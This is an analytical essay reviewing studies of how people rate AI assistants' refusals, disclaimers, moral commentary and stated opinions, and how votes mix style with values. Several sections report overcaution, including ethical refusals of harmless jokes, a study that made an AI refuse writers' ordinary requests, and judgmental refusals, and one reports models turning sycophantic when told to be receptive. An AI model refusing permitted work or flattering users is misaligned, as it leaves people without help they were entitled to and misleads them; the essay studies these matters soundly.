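Refusals are very unpopular on LMArena. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes in which a visitor typed a single prompt and compared two responses. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right on 88% of responses held back for testing.

The classifier distinguishes refusals from disclaimers, which state a reservation but still attempt the task. It also separates ethical reasons, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, such as lacking access to live prices. The last column of the table shows each response type's estimated effect on win rate compared with an ordinary answer, controlling for the competing models, the other response's type, both responses' length and how closely they matched the prompt.

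| Response | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer | Estimated effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | n/a | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% | −7 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% | −10 points |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% | −21 points |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% | −37 points |

(Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because nearly a third of votes were ties.)

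Voters tolerate a disclaimer much better than a refusal. Responses with ethical disclaimers did slightly better overall than ordinary answers, probably because they often competed with refusals. The table gives little information about partial help because Pasch does not treat it as a separate category. Pasch classifies a response that declines a request but offers a legal alternative as a refusal, and a partial answer with reservations as a disclaimer.

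The gap between ethical and technical refusals is more surprising, since the user gets no answer in either case. Pasch suggests that people accept technical limits as facts about the system but feel judged by ethical refusals. If so, many voters are reacting to the reason for the refusal as well as to the missing answer.

But the quality of the competing answer may also explain the gap. If one model says it cannot look up today's gold price, a rival that gives a price without live data has probably made it up. But a rival can write a rude joke that the first model declined to write, and the user gets what they asked for. Voters would then have more reason to prefer a technical refusal than a refusal to write the joke, whatever they think about being judged. Pasch acknowledges that the votes come without reasons, so we cannot use them to tell which explanation is right.

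The subject of the request seems to matter too. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged prompts and 15% for prompts about illicit activity. People may accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it. However, about half the votes on illicit prompts were ties, perhaps because both models had refused. These percentages are also not adjusted for the other response.

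Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent votes from the same site, LMArena. With length held constant, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Refusal language also lowers ratings in PRISM. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points. The HH-RLHF raters generally disliked evasive answers, but they apparently wanted the assistant to refuse violent and illegal requests.

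The two groups of raters do not necessarily have different values. They judged responses to different requests, and they did so from different positions. A visitor to LMArena who types a request usually wants it fulfilled, while the HH-RLHF raters were helping to decide how an assistant should treat everybody. The same person could vote against refusals on LMArena and for them in HH-RLHF without changing their values.

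### Calling a preference unsafe

Movva and colleagues treat the LMArena result as a problem to fix. When they examined the pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature, they found that one model had typically refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The researchers therefore tried changing the votes:

1. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the refusal feature appeared in them.
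2. In up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, they swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner.
3. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the benchmark's safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe responses. After the researchers swapped 1,000 labels, the score rose to 46.2%. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

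The researchers also recalculated LMArena's ranking with the swapped labels. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Attitudes to refusals therefore affect which models rank highest, as well as what a reward model learns.

Movva and colleagues describe the original votes as "unsafe" and "misaligned", which are value judgments, though they sound technical. The votes reflected what the voters actually preferred, so calling them unsafe means that an assistant should refuse such requests whatever the person asking wants. The benchmark cannot prove this, because its builders had to make the same kind of judgment when they decided which responses were safe. The higher score shows that the reward model's ratings now match the builders' judgments more closely.

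There is a good case for making that judgment anyway. If someone asks for help planning a robbery, the vote records whether the would-be robber was satisfied, but not the harm to the shopkeeper. Keeping the original labels would not be neutral either, because a developer who trains on them will get an assistant that helps with robberies. Some voters were probably just curious about what a model would say, and might be horrified to learn that their vote had become a policy for everyone.

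This case rests mainly on protecting other people, so it is weaker when nobody else is at risk. The relabelled feature covers refusals of sexual requests as well as illegal ones. Movva and colleagues also found that avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions lowers the win rate on LMArena by 14 points, even after accounting for refusals, and they list this too as a potentially unsafe preference. If an adult asks for an erotic story about invented characters, it is not obvious who is in danger. A developer may still want to decline because children could be using the site or such stories would embarrass the company. Those reasons have little in common with the reasons for not helping a robber, and using one label for all of them makes it hard to tell which reason applies to a given refusal.

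Swapping a label not only ignores a vote but also records a preference that the voter never expressed. Deleting the pairs would have avoided this, but it would have left the reward model fewer examples of good refusals to learn from. Another option is to leave the votes unchanged and state a separate rule that the assistant will not help with violence, however people vote. Users who disagree with the rule could then at least see it.

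### Refusing for the user's own good

Real refusals usually have mixed motives, so there is little evidence about purely paternalistic ones. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) came close to creating some by making an AI refuse harmless requests from 22 creative writers, to encourage them to think about how much they relied on AI. The writers brought requests from their own work, such as outlining a story or refining a passage, and saw ordinary answers first, then a series of refusals. Each refusal explained why AI was unsuited to the task and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to look for ideas. The requests posed no threat to anyone else or to the company, so only the writer's own good could justify refusing them.

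Even so, some writers welcomed the refusals. The researchers counted writers as more accepting if they were more willing to reflect on their use of AI, rather than ignore the refusal or switch to another system. Acceptance depended largely on the stage of the work. One writer wanted no refusals at the beginning, when ideas are unclear and it is easy to give up. Another found them annoying later, because they spoil the pleasure of writing for someone who already knows what to do. These are context preferences, since they change as the draft progresses.

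Beliefs about writing also mattered. Writers who cared about originality or self-reliance were more open to refusals of creative tasks, but they expected help with grammar and looking things up. One preferred to continue a story alone because "if you ask AI [...], it is not your stuff anymore". This is a conviction rather than a taste, but it concerns how this person wants to write and need not involve any view about how an assistant should treat other people, so it fits the definition of a value preference only loosely.

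Writers also wanted different things from the AI. Those who saw it as a tool disliked explanations that their request was inappropriate, which one writer called "scolding". Those who wanted a collaborator liked encouragement and sometimes took the same explanations as a sign of care. A few wanted a provocateur whose criticism would make them "take up the challenge". Some wanted a collaborator while their ideas were unclear and a provocateur later. A developer who knows only that a writer disliked a refusal cannot tell whether the writer objected to the refusal, its timing or the role the AI took when delivering it.

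The study probably makes refusals look easier to accept than they would be in ordinary use. The writers had volunteered to try them and had already seen the normal answers, so they lost little when the assistant refused. An assistant would also not be paternalistic, in Dworkin's sense, if it refused requests that a writer had asked it to refuse.

Refusals in mental health conversations are less voluntary, and the stakes are higher. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, who rated the psychological effects of refusals in realistic scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the middle of the scale. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. In the interviews, several professionals were wary of letting an AI handle a crisis and supported referring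 people to human care, but recognised that a referral could feel like abandonment.

Respondents also rated the long-term effects of refusals higher than the short-term effects (4.07 compared with 3.49). One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it "did the right thing". A rating collected at the time would have recorded only his initial reaction. His later approval may help justify the refusal, but the refusal was still paternalistic because he had not agreed to it when it happened.

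He also said that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Such referrals were less useful to other people. One user feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door, and said that suggestions to take a walk outside ignored the realities of disability. Whether a refusal is good for someone therefore depends partly on what other help they can get, which an assistant may not know. Developers do not always have a choice, since a California law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws may encourage standard responses that are easy to defend in court but poorly suited to the person.

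### Whether refusals were ever a matter of style

A critic could accept everything so far but deny that it is about style. Style is how an assistant answers, the critic would say, and an assistant that refuses has not answered. The user who asked about the wall has no instructions, however the refusal is worded. On this view, we learn from refusals that people have values about what assistants should do, which nobody doubted, but we learn nothing about hedges or tone.

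The critic is right that refusals are not style. Zhang and colleagues already put them in a separate class, and anyone arguing that style preferences encode values should not use them as evidence. But it is harder to say which other features to exclude. If a feature stops being style whenever it changes what the user receives, then caveats are not style either, because they give the user an extra claim about the world. The same is true of hedges that express real doubt. Style would then cover little more than layout and tone.

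The complaint that caveats are patronizing can express a view about how to treat adults, as it seemed to for the man who objected to the labels on headache pills. The critic could reply that only features that take something away should count, but that rule would again treat both caveats and this complaint as matters of style.

Raters also sometimes have to choose between two refusals, and here wording does make a difference. Pasch found that among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Longer refusals may simply read better, but they may also be more likely to give reasons or suggest alternatives, which is a difference in substance.

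A user in Tang and colleagues' study felt ashamed when an AI told her that she was bringing up something inappropriate. She preferred the approach of the companion app Replika, which says, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." She may have wanted a kinder tone, or she may have believed that an assistant should not blame people for asking. But the kinder version is misleading if the model could discuss the topic and the company has decided that it must not. A user who cares about candour might then prefer the blunt refusal, even though both versions withhold the same information.

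## Moral commentary and stated opinions

Moral commentary is separate from the decision to help, since an assistant can refuse a request without blaming anyone or fulfill it while criticizing the user's behavior. For example, a user might ask for a text message cancelling on a friend's wedding the day before because they have a ticket to a concert at the same time. The assistant could write the message and add a judgment of the request, a general principle or a suggestion for a better way to handle the situation. An opinion on a public controversy is a different kind of moral statement because it need not be about the user. Someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal may have no personal connection with the subject.

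People who dislike such remarks may reject the judgment, the assistant's standing to make it, or the tone.

| Remark | Rejecting the judgment | Rejecting the standing | Rejecting the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the request: "Cancelling now is selfish." | "She has 200 other guests." | "I asked for a text message." | "'Selfish' is harsh." |
| Stating a principle: "Friends keep their promises." | "Not every promise." | "I don't need ethics lessons from software." | "It sounds like a sermon." |
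| Suggesting a better course: "It would be kinder to go and sell your ticket." | "I'd sulk all day, which is worse." | "Whether I go is up to me." | "I'm not a child." |
| Giving an opinion: "Assisted dying should be legal." | "It should not." | "Something millions of people use shouldn't take sides." | "It sounds smug." |

Different changes would satisfy these objectors. Someone who disagrees with the judgment wants a different verdict. Someone who thinks the assistant has no right to judge wants no verdict at all, and should find "Go to the concert, you only live once" just as annoying. Someone who objects to the tone would accept the same verdict in kinder words.

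Only the complaint about tone is plainly about style. The other two involve values, but while saying that it isn't the assistant's place to judge expresses a view about how assistants should behave, someone who denies that cancelling is selfish disagrees with the assistant about friendship and may have no such view.

### Moral judgments in refusals

Li and colleagues counted how often models moralize when they refuse. They gave 16 models the same 200 harmful prompts, which produced 3,200 responses. An AI judge labelled each response in three steps:

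1. It decided whether the response did what the user had asked.
2. If not, it identified the reason the response gave.
3. It recorded how the response worded the refusal, including any apology, moral remark or offer of other help.

The models declined in 77% of cases. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

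An assistant's stated reason for refusing matters because it assigns responsibility for the refusal. An assistant that says "I can't under my rules" attributes the refusal to the company, so the user can accept it without admitting fault, much as a shopper can accept a shop's no-refund policy. Saying "This is wrong" blames the user for asking and presents the judgment as the assistant's own. The two refusals differ partly in presentation, because companies base many of their rules on ethical views. An assistant that cites a rule may be reporting the company's moral judgment without saying so.

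Three of the features Li and colleagues recorded are kinds of moral commentary: calling the request wrong, stating a general moral principle, and suggesting an alternative as morally better. The last was hard to identify. In a check on 100 responses, human coders found 20 such suggestions, but a second AI judge found only six of them and labelled the rest as ordinary offers of help. "I could help you write to your friend" and "It would be better to write to your friend" are close in wording, and a user who feels judged by the second may also feel judged by the first.

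The researchers compared models over time for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. OpenAI's models also became more judgmental over this period, whereas Claude Opus 3, the oldest Anthropic model in the study, already judged requests often. An apology acknowledges that a refusal has a downside for the user. Leaving it out makes sense when the request is for help with a crime, but is harder to defend when the user is in distress. About 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

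A kindly worded response can still judge the user. Some refusals of violent requests expressed concern for the user and recommended seeing a mental health professional. Li and colleagues point out that this treats the request as a sign of illness or bad character, so it can be as judgmental as open criticism.

The study measured what models wrote, not how users reacted, so it cannot show whether anyone felt accused or missed the apologies. Because all the prompts were harmful, the 70% figure also does not show how often assistants moralize about harmless requests, such as one from somebody who wants to skip a wedding.

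### Keeping the verdict and changing the manner

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the manner of a moral comment can change without changing its judgment. The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected posts whose top-ranked comment answered yes. An AI model rewrote these comments to be more receptive. Receptive language here shows willingness to engage with another person's view while still disagreeing with it. It acknowledges the other view, points out areas of agreement, hedges claims and phrases things positively. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases.

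In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants each read five posts from a pool of 100. For each post, they compared an original reply with a more receptive version. Both versions told the asker that they were wrong. Half the originals were human comments and half were model responses.

| Measure | Human comments | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in quality rating, on a seven-point scale | 1.50 | 0.13 |
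| Which reply the asker would listen to, from −2 (original) to +2 (rewrite) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whose advice the participant would rather seek, on the same scale | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The effect is much smaller for model responses, probably in part because they were already more receptive than the Reddit comments. Making a courteous assistant more courteous is therefore unlikely to produce a large gain.

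Participants preferred a gentler delivery even when they agreed with the verdict against the asker. They judged the asker to be in the wrong 61.9% of the time, and in those cases they rated the rewritten human comments 1.66 points higher than the originals, so siding with the asker does not explain the preference. The commenters' standing to judge was not much of an issue either, because the askers had requested a verdict. The preference is therefore close to a pure preference about manner.

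The comparison may not completely isolate style. Receptive language includes hedging, so a rewrite could keep the verdict but sound less certain of it. The rewrites may also have been more fluent. The researchers used only pairs in which rewriting had greatly changed receptiveness, and they left out sensitive subjects such as abuse, where a gentle manner might seem out of place.

Models do not keep manner and verdict apart automatically. Isley and colleagues tested this by presenting the same conflict to a model twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person. They then calculated

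S = P(more blame in the neutral account) + ½ × P(equal blame)

Telling Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive made them judge users more leniently. A model that favours neither version scores 0.5. The instruction alone raised Claude's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, the share of conflicts in which the user was blamed less is 12 percentage points larger than the share in which the user was blamed more.

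A different procedure largely avoided this. The model first wrote its response, then revised the wording while keeping its original judgment. Both models became much more receptive, and their scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50. So style can be separated from judgment, but developers have to design for it. A developer who treats a preference for gentle criticism as harmless style, and trains on it directly, may end up with an assistant that takes the user's side.

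Some tests for sycophancy (deference or flattery toward users) count validation and positive language against a model. The receptive rewrites scored as more sycophantic on these tests even though they kept the judgment that the person was wrong. Training against these scores could therefore remove courtesy along with flattery.

### Whether acknowledgment is a form of respect

A receptive reply to the concertgoer might be: "I can see why you'd hate to miss this. I still think cancelling now would be unfair to your friend." The verdict is much the same as in "Cancelling now is selfish", but the replies differ in more than tone because the first also shows that the user's reasons have some weight.

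Many people think that anyone who judges another person owes them a hearing. On this view, a critic who ignores someone's reasons treats them badly even if the criticism is correct. A rater who picks the receptive reply because of this belief has a value preference, even though both replies reach the same conclusion. Isley and colleagues' participants were mostly judging replies to strangers, which supports this interpretation. They wanted the asker to get a considerate answer, rather than just liking to be spoken to nicely themselves.

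Participants may have preferred the receptive reply for a more practical reason, since they also expected the asker to be more likely to listen to it. Wanting criticism to work is different from thinking that people are owed consideration. A researcher could separate the two by asking about someone who will ignore any criticism, however kind. If participants still preferred the receptive reply, its expected effect could not be the whole reason.

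The procedure that protected the verdict also raises a question of sincerity, because the model settled its judgment first and added most of the acknowledgment afterwards. A user who values acknowledgment as proof that their reasons counted might feel cheated to learn this. However, the model had read the user's account before reaching its judgment, so the acknowledgment may accurately describe what it considered. Whether that is good enough depends on what the user wanted from the acknowledgment, and a user who only wanted a pleasant tone would have no reason to object.

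### Corrections and who may give them

The people in the Reddit posts had asked for a verdict. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) examines a case where the assistant's right to comment is more doubtful. Its 158 participants imagined that they had resolved to improve their behaviour but were about to do the opposite, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure or using a hosepipe despite wanting to save water. They told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

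| Style | Example | Threat to freedom | Anger | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | "You might consider taking public transportation" | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Direct | "You should not use a hosepipe." | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Slip of the tongue | "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider" a watering can | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 |

Even the highest threat rating is well below the midpoint of the scale, so the messages did not outrage most people. But the differences between the polite style and the other two are large for an experiment of this kind.

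Participants found the slips about as threatening as direct orders, even though the chatbot followed its disapproval with a polite suggestion. This suggests that people reacted to the judgment as well as to the phrasing, although some also objected to the tone, which they found sarcastic or rude.

In their comments, participants objected to the direct chatbot for different reasons. One disliked its tone, calling it "bossy". Another questioned its standing to give advice, writing that it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". A third resented getting the judgment from a chatbot and wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct", adding, "I don't want a technological parent". A softer tone might not have helped, since a few participants found the polite chatbot patronizing too. Others wanted it to be firmer, and one had expected it to "call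 out" a bad habit.

The polite style changed both the tone of the advice and what it implied about who decides. Some of the polite messages began "I respect your choice", which implies that the decision is the user's, and "have you considered" leaves more to the user than "you should not". Because the averages combine the two effects, the reduced feeling of threat can't be attributed to tone alone.

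Cox and colleagues found no sign that people mind direct orders more when the orders are for their own good, as they should if they objected mainly to paternalism. Participants rated direct messages about diet, sleep and money as more persuasive (2.84) than those about travel, water and voting (2.39). Anger was also slightly lower for the personal topics, though that difference could be due to chance. People may think a chatbot has even less business commenting on their civic duties than on their personal choices. They may also just care less about water use than about their health.

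### Whether raters reward ethical content

Complaints about preachy assistants might lead one to expect that raters vote against ethical content. In two of three datasets that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined, they tended to vote for it. An AI annotator marked which of two responses included "more ethical considerations", or neither. The researchers then compared these marks with the raters' choices, using a measure they call strength:

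strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator found a difference. Agreement is how often raters chose the response with more ethical considerations in those pairs. Strength is zero if raters choose at random or if the annotator never finds a difference.

| Dataset | Relevance | Agreement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 48% | about 64% | 0.13 |
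| MultiPref | 27% | about 66% | 0.08 |
| LMArena | 19% | about 49% | 0.00 |

PRISM has the highest strength mostly because ethics comes up more often in its conversations. When responses differed noticeably in ethical content, MultiPref's raters favoured it about as much as PRISM's did. LMArena's visitors were indifferent on average, which could mean that few of them cared or that their preferences cancelled out.

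These results are weak evidence that people like moral commentary. An answer about abortion can cover the ethical arguments on both sides without judging the person who asked. Raters in all three datasets also preferred longer responses, which have more room for ethical discussion, and the measure does not control for length.

Movva and colleagues did control for length, and one of their features is closer to unwanted moralizing. In Community Alignment, raters preferred responses that gave practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. Raters differed more over this feature than over most others. The average effect was 0.39, with an estimated standard deviation between raters of 0.22. The model assumes that raters' effects follow a bell curve, which would put only about 4% of them below zero, meaning that they prefer the critique. The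 disagreement is therefore mostly about how strongly raters prefer practical answers.

The datasets are compatible if people welcome ethics when they ask an ethical question and dislike it when they ask for something practical. For many raters, this would be a context preference, as they may simply want an answer to the question they asked. Some could also believe that a request for help with an itinerary doesn't give the AI standing to comment on the ethics of tourism. The Community Alignment feature combines useful suggestions with the absence of critique, so it cannot show how many raters thought this way.

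Models differ little in how much they raise ethical considerations. Findeis and colleagues compared ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with GPT-4o on 500 ordinary prompts. Scores for ethical considerations ranged only from −0.06 to 0.11, while those for bold and italic text ranged from −0.50 to 0.71.

### Opinions on public controversies

On controversial subjects, PRISM's raters marked down both definite opinions (by 8 points) and refusals to give any opinion (by 14). These penalties mean that a response with the feature would beat one without it about 46% and 43% of the time, respectively. Both penalties are modest, so many raters must have chosen the less popular kind of response.

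Movva and colleagues conclude that raters want the assistant to engage with the question in a balanced way. Other results from the dataset support this. Responses in a neutral tone that avoid partisan language gain 9 points, and responses that address questions about abortion with substantive information gain 11. An assistant asked about assisted dying could describe the safeguards that different countries use, explain what supporters and opponents fear, and add nothing else. This would avoid both penalties if raters dislike refusals to give an opinion mainly because they contain little information. That explanation is plausible because the responses in PRISM often differ in whether the model engages with the question at all.

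A preference for balance could come from a belief that people should make up their own minds, which is a reason to want the arguments without the AI's opinion. Some PRISM participants wrote that AI should leave decisions to humans. But the same averages could have other causes.

Raters may have objected to particular opinions rather than to opinions in general. Suppose half the raters agree with an opinionated response and choose it 60% of the time, while the other half disagree and choose it 32% of the time. The response then wins 46% of the time overall, which matches the 8-point penalty. Many of these raters would have been happy with an assistant that took their side.

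The two penalties may also come from different people, some who dislike evasion and others who dislike stated opinions. If so, giving everybody a balanced summary would be a compromise that neither group thinks ideal, or that the first group considers another evasion.

Tone explains only part of the pattern. Raters who dislike inflammatory language may accept the same opinion in calmer words, but those who think an assistant with millions of users should stay out of politics will still object, and might find the calm version more worrying because it is more persuasive.

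Neutrality also encodes values, because somebody has to decide which questions are controversial. Few people would want a balanced summary of the arguments for and against slavery. Someone who considers abortion equally settled, in either direction, may see even a politely worded balanced answer as a moral error.

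## What a person's choices reveal about their values

The same vote can come from taste, circumstances or values, and collecting more votes often doesn't reveal which. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose a person compares responses A and B. Let s be the difference in style, such as how much shorter A is, and let v be the difference in something the person might value, such as how far A leaves the decision to the user. The person attaches a weight to each difference, w_s and w_v, and chooses A with probability

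P(A chosen) = σ(w_s·s + w_v·v)

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. Now suppose that the shorter answers in a dataset are shorter because they leave out advice, so that s and v are equal in every pair. The formula then reduces to

P(A chosen) = σ((w_s + w_v)·s)

Votes can show the combined weight a person gives to the differences between two responses, but not how much weight each difference gets. People with very different motives will vote the same way until they see a pair in which the differences conflict, such as a short answer that makes the decision and a long one that leaves it open.

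| What the person cares about | Weights (w_s, w_v) | Chance of choosing the short answer when it also leaves the decision open | Chance of choosing the short answer when it makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only brevity | (0.8, 0) | 69% | 69% |
| Both equally | (0.4, 0.4) | 69% | 50% |
| Only who decides | (0, 0.8) | 69% | 31% |

Even a million votes would not distinguish these people if every pair of responses differed in the same ways. If a developer assumed all three like brevity, the assistant would give short, decisive answers to someone who dislikes them.

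Differences between responses are seldom correlated this strongly in real datasets, but weaker correlations still make their weights harder to estimate. In an ordinary regression with two explanatory variables, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95, a study needs about ten times as many votes to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated variables. It is more efficient to write responses that change one feature and keep the other fixed, as Isley and colleagues did when they softened the tone of moral criticism but kept its verdict.

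That remedy fails when the feature is itself the stance, as with a refusal to explain how to open a locked shed, because no experiment can vary one without the other. A researcher could still investigate why raters favour the refusal, for instance by telling some of them that the user owns the shed.

### What AI models infer from ambiguous choices

Developers who personalise assistants often have a model guess what a user wants from the user's past choices. When the options a user chose share both a value and a surface feature, the model has to assume which of them matters to the user. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which one models assume.

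They invented users who choose between AI agents. Each user prefers one value to another, such as avoiding harm to correcting past errors. The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each user's choices also tie the preferred value to a surface feature, such as formal address or frequent progress reports. The test has three steps:

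1. A model reads up to 40 choices by one user. In one example, the user keeps choosing a legal assistant that avoids harm and reports often over one that corrects past errors and reports rarely.
2. The researchers swap the surface features. The user now faces an assistant that avoids harm but reports rarely, and another that corrects errors and reports often.
3. The model predicts the user's choice. Predicting the harm-avoiding assistant counts as following the value.

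Nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases on average, and none did so in more than 40%. The number of examples made almost no difference. The formula implies this, because 40 tied choices give no more information about the separate weights than a handful do. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Having the models reason step by step before answering lowered the average to 25%.

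The 30% figure measures the models' default assumption, which favours the surface feature. It is not an error rate, because the examples fit both interpretations equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. They did not test people on the swapped choices, so we don't know whether people given the same examples would do better.

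In a follow-up, the researchers removed the ambiguity about the task by telling the models to go by the user's underlying value, but the average rose only to 33%. The same models were accurate when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

To build the test, the researchers also needed surface features that carry no values. They had GPT-4o propose pairs of trivial, morally neutral preferences about AI agents. Then 28 crowdworkers rated these pairs, mixed with pairs of real values, on a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference). The values averaged −0.98, while the preferences meant to be trivial averaged only 0.34. The researchers kept 20 pairs that raters placed on the shallow side, but the low average suggests that people do not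 see such features as purely a matter of taste. Someone may want frequent progress reports, for example, to stay in charge of what the agent does.

Ghate and colleagues also made style and values conflict, but told the models what the user preferred instead of leaving them to infer it. Their four value dimensions, which come from research comparing national cultures, are traditional, secular-rational, survival (putting economic and physical security first) and self-expression. The four style dimensions are length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They combined 18 sets of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 fictional users.

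The response pairs are synthetic too. GPT-4o wrote two answers to questions from PRISM, such as whether family is important, with one answer from each side of a value, and then rewrote the answers in different styles. Six reward models, including general language models acting as judges, had to pick the response that suited a given user. When the researchers supplied only the relevant preferences, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. When they supplied the user's full profile of about 200 value statements and four style statements, no model was right more than 75% of the time.

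In the conflict cases, the models chose between a response that fitted the user's values but had the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted the values less well. Without instructions about which to put first, they favoured style by an average margin of 33 percentage points, or roughly two to one. The imbalance persisted when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind.

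These conflict cases have no correct answer, since nobody asked users which response they preferred. The design also treats style and values as independent, so it leaves out the people this dispute is about, those whose style preferences express their values. Someone might want tentative answers because they think an assistant should be candid about its doubts. *EVALUESTEER* would treat this as a style preference for low confidence. If a model followed that preference at the expense of the person's religious outlook, it would count as putting style before values, even though it had put one value before another.

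### What people say matters and what they reward

Chen and colleagues used the stated priorities and ratings of 1,396 people who took part in PRISM. The survey covered seven attributes, including safety, factual accuracy, fluency and reflecting the participant's own values. Participants then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so the researchers could compare different responses to the same person's question.

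They first estimated how twelve features of the text related to the scores, holding the other features and the model's identity constant. The table lists four of these features, and its last column gives the estimated standard deviation of each feature's effect across people.

| Feature | Average change in score for one standard deviation more of it | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 4.39 |
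| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 1.97 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 | 0.99 (may be zero) |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | −2.14 | 3.43 |

The next analysis tested whether people reward what they say they care about. If people like caveats because they care about safety, then participants who put safety first should give higher scores to responses with more caution markers. Across all seven attributes, a priority one standard deviation higher added an average of 0.09 points to the weight on the matching text measure (standard error 0.08), so the true figure could easily be zero.

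The link did appear with models' reputations, which are other participants' average judgments of how safe, factual or fluent each model's responses were. When one analysis included all the measures, the average coefficient was 0.85 for reputations and 0.00 for the text measures. The relationship disappeared when each priority was paired with the reputation for a different attribute, so participants were not merely favouring the better models.

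Participants' reactions to cautious phrases revealed little about their concern for safety, which weakens the claim that preferences about caveats encode values. A higher priority on safety added only 0.20 points to the weight on caution markers, with a standard error of 0.17. Participants who put safety first also seemed to penalise refusal language a little less, by 0.40 points, but the researchers tested many such pairings, so this result could be due to chance.

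Yet the same participants scored models that others found safe 0.88 points higher. Their priorities did matter to their choices, but not through the phrases that the researchers counted. People did not find responses with more caution markers safer. This makes some sense, because the list of markers includes "risk", "ethical" and "respectfully" as well as advice to consult a professional, so an essay on investment risk would score as cautious. Someone who wants safe answers can also dislike stock warnings that don't seem to make anything safer.

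The study partly supports the argument, but less strongly than the 0.85 suggests. The strongest links were for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43), and wanting well-written answers is hardly a view about who should decide or which risks are acceptable. For the attribute "reflects my values or cultural perspectives", the coefficient was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.29. The 21 models' reputations were also highly correlated across attributes (0.92 on average), which is the problem of tied differences again. A model that people found safe was usually one they found fluent and helpful too. After the researchers removed this general reputation for quality, the average link fell to 0.29 but remained detectable.

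### Opposed preferences behind a small average

The average effect of caution markers is 0.05, but some people could like them while others dislike them. The spread between people therefore matters as much as the average, and measuring it requires repeated ratings from the same people.

Participants disliked refusal language on average, but their preferences varied widely. The average weight on it was −2.14, with a standard deviation of 3.43. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 27% of participants scored responses higher for containing refusals or AI disclaimers, other things being equal.

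The data do not show stable differences in how people react to caution. The estimated spread in their reactions is under one point on a 100-point scale and could be zero. Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder estimate that relies on fewer assumptions. It allows for a spread of up to about 4.5 points, so it remains possible that some people favor caution while others dislike it, but it could not confirm stable differences over refusals either. People may also disagree sharply about particular kinds of warning that a count of phrases does not distinguish.

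Tables are a clearer case of hidden disagreement. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a model of individual preferences to about 115,000 LMArena votes. Responses with a table win 54% of the time, which suggests mild approval overall, but an estimated 42% of users prefer responses without one. This estimate also assumes that preferences follow a bell curve. Disagreement this large over something as innocent as a table shows that opposed preferences need not involve values.

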